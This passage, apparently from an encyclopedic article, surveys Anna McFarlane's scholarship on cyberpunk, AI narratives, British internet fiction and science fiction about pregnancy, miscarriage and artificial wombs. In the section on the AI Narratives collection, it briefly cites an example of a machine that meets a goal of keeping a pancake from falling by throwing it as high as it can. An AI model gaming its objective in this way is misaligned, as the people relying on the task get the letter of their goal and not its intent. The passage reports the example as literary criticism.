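McFarlane's most direct treatment of artificial intelligence is a chapter in *AI Narratives* (Cave, Dihal and Dillon, 2020), an Oxford University Press collection of sixteen chapters on imagined intelligent machines from Homer to the present. Sarah Dillon, one of the editors, had supervised McFarlane's doctorate. The collection came out of workshops that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge ran with the Royal Society. The editors argue that stories about intelligent machines matter because they form the background against which people develop and judge real systems.

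In a review of the collection, Henrickson (2020) quotes McFarlane as saying that cyberpunk is no longer simply a genre but a "mode", a way of representing and questioning the role of algorithms and the power of data over people's lives. McFarlane and her co-editors made the same shift from genre to mode in the *Companion*. She adds that cyberpunk diagnoses the present state of technology rather than trying to predict the future. In its diagnosis, people are already cyborgs, "components in a system that we cannot completely understand".

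On McFarlane's account, people are already components of the machine, so they have no neutral position from which to decide whether to trust it. In many stories about AI, by contrast, a person confronts the machine from outside and has to make that decision. People can be components without seeing how the whole machine works. Someone who watches a recommended video, for instance, supplies a little data that helps determine what the next viewer sees, and neither of them can inspect the calculation.

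The claim that people are already cyborgs goes back to Haraway, and it is easier to accept if "cyborg" means anyone who depends on technology. But people have long depended on systems they do not understand, such as banking and the electricity grid. The part of McFarlane's claim about data is more specific, because an electricity grid does not normally adjust to data about an individual customer's opinions.

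Henrickson admired the collection but found its analyses less imaginative than she expected. She thought most of them repeated the familiar view that intelligent machines are superhuman, slaves, or both, and that their value always depends on human control. That complaint does not fit what she quotes from McFarlane, since a component in a system does not control it. Henrickson also argued that the book never deals adequately with the possibility that machines have an intellectual life of their own. This criticism may apply better to McFarlane, because the sentences Henrickson quotes from her are about what algorithms do to people. McFarlane came closer to considering that possibility in her work on Gibson, where she asked whether his AIs count as alive.

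In the final chapter of the collection, Gabriel Recchia uses computational methods to study AI in English-language films and television. He finds that the word "control" comes up often, and he regrets that screenwriters prefer robot rebellions to the ways real systems fail. One of his examples is a machine that has to keep a pancake from falling and does so by throwing it as high as it can. McFarlane's description of cyberpunk suggests that this criticism applies less to part of science fiction, because a story about the power of data does not need the machines to rebel.

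### The internet in British fiction

McFarlane returned to algorithms in *Speculative Fiction of the 2010s* (McFarlane, 2024), a chapter in a Bloomsbury volume on British novels of that decade. Most of the chapter is about political division, including the Scottish and Brexit referendums and the effects of austerity. She regards the internet as one of the causes, because social media companies earn money from attention and so favour whatever keeps people clicking, which she thinks has driven people further apart. She also mentions Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance and Cambridge Analytica's use of personal data for political advertising. Since the chapter is a survey of fiction, she asserts these effects more than she demonstrates them.

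She does not think the technology is only harmful. She opens with Adam Roberts's *New Model Army* (2010), in which mercenaries vote on strategy in real time through wikis. She reads them as a new kind of collective power in a Europe where nation states have collapsed. She also draws on Mark Fisher, whom she considers the most important British writer of the period to work between theory and speculative fiction. Fisher called social media "enemy territory" but believed the left could occupy it, and McFarlane finds the same mixture of pessimism and hope in the decade's novels.

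Her main example is Tim Maughan's *Infinite Detail* (2019), which alternates between chapters set before and after the internet shuts down. In the earlier chapters, activists in the Stokes Croft area of Bristol have jammed the internet and replaced it with a local network called Flex. Residents wear smart glasses, or "spex", and cover the streets with virtual graffiti. In the later chapters, the UK has no rule of law or reliable supplies, and a girl named Mary draws portraits of the dead for their families. The ghosts she seems to see are the last moments that Flex recorded. McFarlane connects this with Fisher's interest in hauntology, the way lost possibilities persist in the present.

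McFarlane discusses the problems the experiment causes for local people. A shopkeeper has to replace his surveillance equipment to keep his insurance premiums down. A delivery driver must leave the area to find out what jobs she has that day, and so must her daughter, who gets her shifts by phone. Some people also see the activists as gentrifiers. McFarlane argues that these problems show how far working people already depend on a few giant companies. The argument is persuasive, though it also means that the demonstration is hardest on the people with the least secure jobs.

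In the novel's New York, automation does similar harm without needing much intelligence or doing anything its owners did not intend. Smart bins refund the deposit on a drinks can directly to whoever bought it, so homeless people can no longer live by collecting cans. Self-driving cars have replaced taxi drivers, and McFarlane points out that the gig economy has become obsolete here soon after it appeared.

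In her conclusion, she names artificial intelligence, along with surveillance capitalism and the Silicon Valley monopolies, among the systems that threaten and entangle people. She writes that the internet's need for clicks changes behaviour "imperceptibly" and leaves people feeling that they do not control their collective direction. This resembles her earlier picture of people as components, but here she is more interested in ways out. She cites Cory Doctorow's *Walkaway* (2017), whose characters leave mainstream digital society to build something new. She also quotes, as a possible manifesto for this kind of fiction, a speech in which the leader of Maughan's activists warns that the economy would collapse without the internet.

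### A panel and a podcast

McFarlane does not appear to have published any statement on AI policy or on the risk of advanced AI systems causing a catastrophe. She touched on related topics in two public conversations.

McFarlane spoke on a panel with Haraway and the novelist Temi Oh on 6 March 2025, as part of a series called "The Age of Mistrust?". The British Academy's *Suspicious Minds* (2025) page lists the rise of AI, misinformation and political tension among the Academy's reasons for holding the series. The organisers asked the speakers to bring examples from books, film and television, including hopeful ones. Glyn Morgan, McFarlane's former co-editor at *Vector*, chaired the panel. In a post that McFarlane shared that evening, he listed AI among the topics, along with body horror, traumatic pregnancy, climate change, translation and empathy, but he did not attribute an opinion on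 AI to any of the speakers.

The other was the 16 December 2024 episode of *A Meal of Thorns*, on Adam Roberts's *The This* (2022). The podcast's host, Jake Casella Brookins, invites a guest to discuss one book at length. The podcast's posts announcing the episode mention cyberpunk, loneliness and, as a joke that doesn't summarize McFarlane's opinion, the question of whether social media is "maybe slightly bad, actually".

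Roberts's *The This* suits her interests well. Users of its social network have an implant injected into the roof of the mouth. It grows into the brain and lets them communicate without a phone. Two centuries later, according to Strange Horizons, a young soldier is fighting a hive mind that wants to replace humanity as the next stage of evolution. Di Filippo (2022), in *Paul Di Filippo Reviews The This by Adam Roberts*, contrasted the novel with recent ones by Rudy Rucker, in which similar implants bring people greater understanding. Rucker and Di Filippo both had stories in *Mirrorshades*. Roberts himself had imagined a connected crowd more hopefully in *New Model Army*, whose soldiers keep their separate votes.

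## What does she argue about science fiction and medicine?

McFarlane treats medical science fiction much as she treats cyberpunk, as a way of looking at the present. She and Gavin Miller set out this position in 2016, and she has since applied it mainly to pregnancy. In her more recent work on artificial wombs, she has given more weight to the idea that science fiction can also help people prepare for technologies that don't exist yet.

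### The Glasgow project

Miller thought research on literature and medicine focused too narrowly on a few genres. He told The Medicine Maker that scholars favoured short poems about illness, along with novels, biographies and memoirs, because these seemed likely to promote empathy between doctor and patient. Only about 80 of the roughly 2,700 fiction entries in New York University's database of literature and medicine were science fiction. He applied for a Wellcome Trust seed award, a small grant meant to start larger research.

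Miller proposed three approaches to keep the project from becoming a list of gadgets that novelists thought of first. Wellcome's grant record lists the approaches as public engagement, utopian extrapolation and socio-political critique. That is, science fiction can involve the public in medical questions, imagine where medical progress might lead a society, or use an invented world to criticise the actual one. A BMJ blog post calling for papers for the project's special journal issue also invited work on science fiction motifs in research announcements and on the look of science fiction in healthcare settings.

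McFarlane and Miller ran a workshop on medicine and utopia in February 2016. According to the University of Glasgow's *Workshop* notice, the speakers included Richard Ashcroft, a bioethics professor who studies his field as a kind of utopian thought. The Wellcome project's concluding conference followed on 4 July. Its organisers asked how far imagined medical futures affect everyday medicine and the work of experts.

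The project's short-story competition attracted more than 600 entries. Creative-writing students shortlisted twenty, which went into *A Practical Guide to the Resurrected*. Miller said that every shortlisted story presented its medical innovation as problematic or disturbing, and that perhaps half had a dystopian background. None was utopian, which he put down to length, since a utopia usually needs a visitor and a long guided tour, while a story about a rebel in a bad society fits into a few thousand words. This is plausible, but the students' taste may also have played a part, and Miller admitted he could not speak for the hundreds of other entries.

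### The 2016 editorial

Miller and McFarlane edited the special issue of the BMJ journal *Medical Humanities*. Gubacsi describes the issue as a response to a familiar headline, "Science Fiction Becomes Science Fact". In their introduction, Miller and McFarlane argue that such headlines give readers too narrow an idea of what the genre does.

Scholars who study science now see science fiction as part of the technoscientific imaginary, the shared pictures of future science and technology that shape research, investment and public hopes. Miller and McFarlane note that these scholars had already moved on from a narrower view of science fiction as a pleasant way to teach the public about research. An unsigned entry at Critical Posthumanism describes the imaginary as a community's sense of what technology can do, which makes scientific development "a priority and an expectation". For example, a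 story in which doctors regrow a lost limb may make research on regrowing limbs seem worth funding.

According to the editorial, this account is correct but incomplete, because it makes every story sound like an appeal for funds. Science fiction can also offer "concrete alternatives to hegemonic narratives of medical progress", that is, to the dominant story that medicine simply keeps improving. And it can remind readers that people are making "the future" now, through decisions that could have gone differently.

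The last part of the argument relies on "cognitive estrangement", the critic Darko Suvin's term for the way science fiction makes readers see their own world as strange. An invented technology explains why the story's world differs from ours. Readers then notice what the two worlds have in common, so a story can succeed even if its technology never works. Miller made the same point to The Medicine Maker about H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*. The novel shows what it is like for a confident imperial power to be colonised, so it isn't a fault that the Martians have not invaded.

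Miller's medical example was Hannah Harper's "Project Seahorse", a story from a different competition in which men can become pregnant and the state and the media control their bodies. He thought readers would be appalled, and might then wonder what the law and public opinion already do to pregnant women, especially famous ones. This reading doesn't depend on whether men will ever become pregnant, because the change of sex serves to make a familiar kind of control easier to notice.

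Miller and McFarlane conclude that medicine needs literary critics to read these stories, because sociologists and historians lack the training and vocabulary to understand the stories' politics. The conclusion favours their own profession, and it is only partly right, since close reading cannot establish whether a novel affected research funding or changed anyone's mind about a treatment. *Otherness, Cloning, and Morality in John Wyndham’s The Midwich Cuckoos (1957)*, a 2021 article, cites their editorial to justify taking a novel about alien children seriously in medical ethics.

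### Nursing in Naomi Mitchison's fiction

In her 2019 article on Naomi Mitchison, McFarlane uses estrangement to explain Mitchison's whole career. Mitchison served for several months in the First World War as a Voluntary Aid Detachment nurse, a volunteer organised by the British Red Cross to support professional nurses. Her letters to her mother describe amputations and septic wounds in detail, but she blamed her own faintness on the smell. She later wrote that the pain she saw had affected her so drastically that she had to get it down on paper, and that one result was her first novel, *The Conquered*, about the Roman conquest of Gaul. McFarlane argues that the distant setting let Mitchison write about the war indirectly, and that she continued to do so when she moved to science fiction.

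For example, in Mitchison's *Memoirs of a Spacewoman* (1962), the narrator meets five-armed, starfish-like aliens who do not think in pairs. She realises that her own tendency to divide things into good and evil, or black and white, may come from having a body with two matching sides. Mitchison uses the aliens to ask how much of human thought depends on anatomy and how much on society.

The activism in McFarlane's title comes from what she calls Mitchison's sense of being "on call". Mitchison knew first aid and so felt obliged to give it, and her characters feel the same. In *We Have Been Warned* (1935), Dione, an upper-middle-class socialist, bandages a marcher after a policeman hits him. When the officer says the man was about to kick the policeman's horse, she briefly sympathises with the horse, then remembers the injured man and shouts at the officer. In *Solution Three* (1974), most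 people are clones and society regards heterosexual reproduction as deviant. Miryam, a scientist who has travelled to Mongolia to study a crop virus, starts treating local people almost without meaning to.

McFarlane also uses Mitchison to challenge a common idea about the medical humanities. The physician Rita Charon's "narrative medicine" holds that doctors who are good at understanding stories can practise with more empathy, so the humanities add empathy to medicine's science. McFarlane argues that Mitchison acquired empathy while nursing on the wards and took it into her fiction. Mitchison's example is enough to show that this can happen, but it is hard to know how much of her empathy came from nursing, because she also came from a family of politically engaged intellectuals.

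Mitchison's interest in eugenics is harder to reconcile with the argument. She was a Life Fellow of the Eugenics Society, and in 1932 she edited a children's reference book that included an essay by the zoologist John Baker, who recommended preventing "feeble-minded" people from having children. McFarlane reports both facts, but points out that Baker's opinion need not have been Mitchison's. She treats the essay mainly as evidence that Mitchison was willing to consider radically different societies. The essay is also evidence that Mitchison's empathy had limits, at least as an editor.

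### Pregnancy, horror and loss

McFarlane's British Academy project, "Products of Conception", was named after the clinical term for pregnancy tissue. In her 2018 account of the project, she observed that even pregnancy advice books contain very little about miscarriage or what to do if you need an abortion. Science fiction and horror have dealt with such subjects since *Frankenstein*, in which a man creates a living being by himself and is horrified by it. Mary Shelley had lost a premature baby, and dreamed that rubbing it by the fire brought it back to life. McFarlane follows the theme through *Brave New World* to films such as *Alien*, *The Brood* and *Rosemary's Baby*.

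She found the same imagery in memoirs. Alice Jolly drew on the gothic to describe miscarriage and stillbirth, and Anne Enright compared alien abduction with the Catholic Church's intrusion into women's bodies. McFarlane tentatively suggests that women turn to lurid genres because the taboo leaves them without ordinary language. But Jolly and Enright are both novelists, who might borrow from other genres more readily than most people.

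Her evidence that science fiction can give people a shared language is stronger. Campaigners for women's rights in the United States, Ireland and Argentina have worn the red capes of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, and onlookers know what the costume means. But it stands for forced pregnancy, so it has little to offer someone who has lost a pregnancy she wanted.

McFarlane wrote about that experience in her 2023 article on Paul McAuley's novel *Austral* (2017). The novel is set in a warmer Antarctica that people have begun to settle. Its narrator, Austral, is a "husky", a woman whose parents had her genes edited so that she could survive the cold. The government denies huskies full citizenship and will not let them leave the continent. Austral, a prison guard, kidnaps her cousin and flees across the wilderness, telling the story to the child she is carrying. Readers learn only in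 the last pages that she miscarried at about twelve weeks.

The doctors tell Austral to think of the pregnancy as an embryo that failed to progress. McFarlane argues that the form of the novel contradicts them, because Austral has shaped her whole account around her daughter. Her best evidence is a bend in the railway line that Austral is working on as a convict. Settlers in Antarctica have adopted Icelandic tales of hidden people and respect certain rocks as "elf stones". Although the tales are fiction, the builders bent the track to avoid one of these stones. Austral realises that her lost daughter has bent her life in the same way.

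McFarlane uses the novel to revise a well-known argument about politics and children. The critic Lee Edelman coined "reproductive futurism" for politics that appeals to an idealised child and so keeps society as it is. Rebekah Sheldon extended this to climate change, arguing that talk of saving the planet for the next generation makes the future sound stable and knowable, which discourages more radical action. Both wrote about the child as a symbol, while McFarlane looks at the woman who expected a child and no longer does. This woman has lost the future she imagined and has to find another way to relate to time, and McFarlane thinks everyone has to do something similar because of climate change.

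Taking this grief seriously creates a problem for feminists, because opponents of abortion want people to see every fetus as a person. One solution is to say that a fetus is a person if the pregnant woman regards it as one. The philosopher Amy Mullin objects that people do not normally decide what a being is worth by adopting someone else's opinion. She would respect the woman's autonomy whatever the fetus's status.

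McFarlane prefers an approach from the theorist Karen Barad, who argues that things have no fixed boundaries before people examine them. Where someone draws the boundary, or makes the "cut", helps determine what the thing is. This explains how the same pregnancy can be a daughter to Austral and a failed embryo to her doctors. The approach does not settle whose boundary should count when people disagree, so Mullin's answer is more useful in an argument about abortion law.

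McFarlane's comparison of miscarriage with climate change works better for grief than for what people can know about causes and predict. She emphasises that miscarriages often have no clear cause, and that the future is completely open. But climate change has known causes, and scientists can predict a good deal of it. She cites a report that attributes 71% of carbon emissions to 100 corporations. Even in the novel, Austral wonders whether a punch from the child's father caused her miscarriage.

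### Artificial wombs and the return of prediction

McFarlane places *Austral* in a British tradition that is less concerned with religion than American fiction about reproduction is. British writers often worry about who will pay. "Ectogenesis on the NHS", her chapter in Vint and Buran's collection *Technologies of Feminist Speculative Fiction* (2022), is about this concern. Ectogenesis is gestation in an artificial womb, and the NHS is Britain's public health service.

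She explained the chapter's background in an interview with Hibino, *Science Fiction and Ectogenesis* (2024). Early in the twentieth century, writers associated artificial wombs with eugenics. J. B. S. Haldane, Mitchison's brother, discussed them in *Daedalus* (1924), and in *Brave New World* Aldous Huxley imagined a world state that produces babies on conveyor belts. In the 1970s, feminists saw artificial wombs as a possible means of liberation. Shulamith Firestone thought they could free women from pregnancy, which she considered central to their oppression, though she warned that existing institutions might use the technology to control women further. In Marge Piercy's *Woman on the Edge of Time*, the babies of an equal society float together in a huge tank, but the heroine feels that women have lost something.

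The recent British novels are more individualistic. In Helen Sedgwick's *The Growing Season* (2017), parents carry the fetus in a wearable bag similar to the "biobags" researchers have used for fetal lambs. McFarlane reads this novel and Rebecca Ann Smith's *Baby X* (2016) as responses to anxiety about privatisation. She also connects them with the "postcode lottery", in which a patient's address affects how much public support they get for fertility treatment.

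These examples suit the 2016 editorial well. The device has the same function each time, but it looks like a factory, a commune or a consumer product depending on what worried people when the author was writing. But a few prominent books cannot represent a century of fiction, and Piercy's heroine shows that writers within one period could be ambivalent.

The bioethicist Evie Kendal has argued that such images may put people off a useful technology. Her example is the scene in *The Matrix* where the hero wakes in a pod, covered in slime and with tubes attached to him. McFarlane told Hibino that she finds science fiction valuable for thinking through a technology's ethical, legal and social consequences. This doesn't fully answer Kendal, because a film can raise good questions and still frighten people. The idea of a technoscientific imaginary also implies that fiction can increase or reduce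 support for research.

After joining Lancaster's project on human reproduction, McFarlane reconsidered whether science fiction predicts the future. She likes Ursula K. Le Guin's statement that it describes rather than predicts, but in a blog post for the university she asked why, in that case, it deals with the future so much. Now that artificial wombs have shown promise in the laboratory, she finds it useful to read Haldane and Firestone as "a kind of futurology". She is aware that this has a political drawback, because critics of capitalism tend to prefer the descriptive view, while technology companies can make use of the predictive one. One of her examples is the novelist Neal Stephenson, who worked on Jeff Bezos's space programme. She wants to keep both views, and recommends talking about "futures" in the plural.

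This is a change of emphasis from the editorial, and it takes her further from Miller, who said in 2018 that forecasting was largely incidental to the genre. With Hibino she made some tentative forecasts. She thought countries with large public health systems, such as Britain and Japan, might come to see ectogenesis as normal fairly quickly. She suspected the United States would struggle because of its unequal health coverage and strong conservative religious groups. These forecasts depend on knowledge of health systems and religion, and the novels add little to them.

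She has also kept up the descriptive approach. At the conference she organised at Lancaster in 2024, Sophie Jones gave a keynote on nausea and vomiting in pregnancy, a problem worth writing about even without new technology. The other keynote speaker, Heather Latimer, connected reproduction with the climate crisis and colonialism, according to Lancaster University's *Reproduction and Speculative Cultures Conference Report December 2024* (2024).

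### The *Edinburgh Companion* and the books to come

McFarlane, Miller and Donna McCormack edited *The Edinburgh Companion to Science Fiction and the Medical Humanities*, published in March 2025. McCormack had written about organ transplantation in Nalo Hopkinson's novel *Brown Girl in the Ring* for the 2016 special issue. The publisher describes the book as concerned, like the editorial, with how ideas of the future affect the present. It also says that science fiction can express the experience of illness without realism, much as McFarlane had argued about pregnancy. McFarlane has written a book about Gibson, but the chapter on him, *Objects, Embodiment, and Patterning Disability in William Gibson*, is by Murray (2025).

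Her second monograph, forthcoming from Liverpool University Press, is about pregnancy in science fiction, fantasy and horror. In 2024 she was calling it *Bleeding Genres*, a title she had already used for a 2019 lecture on *Frankenstein* and Lars von Trier's film *Antichrist*. The phrase suggests both blood and genres running into one another. She returned to the idea in her March 2026 article on Louisa Hall's novel *Reproduction*. According to QEPNT's summary, the article looks at how Hall combines references to *Frankenstein* with a dystopian style and contemporary American politics.

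She is also editing another anthology, *Our Glorious Progeny*, with the novelist Oliver K. Langmead. Luna Press plans to publish it in March 2027, according to *Langmead and McFarlane join Luna with Stellar Anthology, Our Glorious Progeny*. Twelve writers, including Adam Roberts and Aliya Whiteley, will contribute stories about the future of human reproduction, on themes such as genome editing and artificial wombs.
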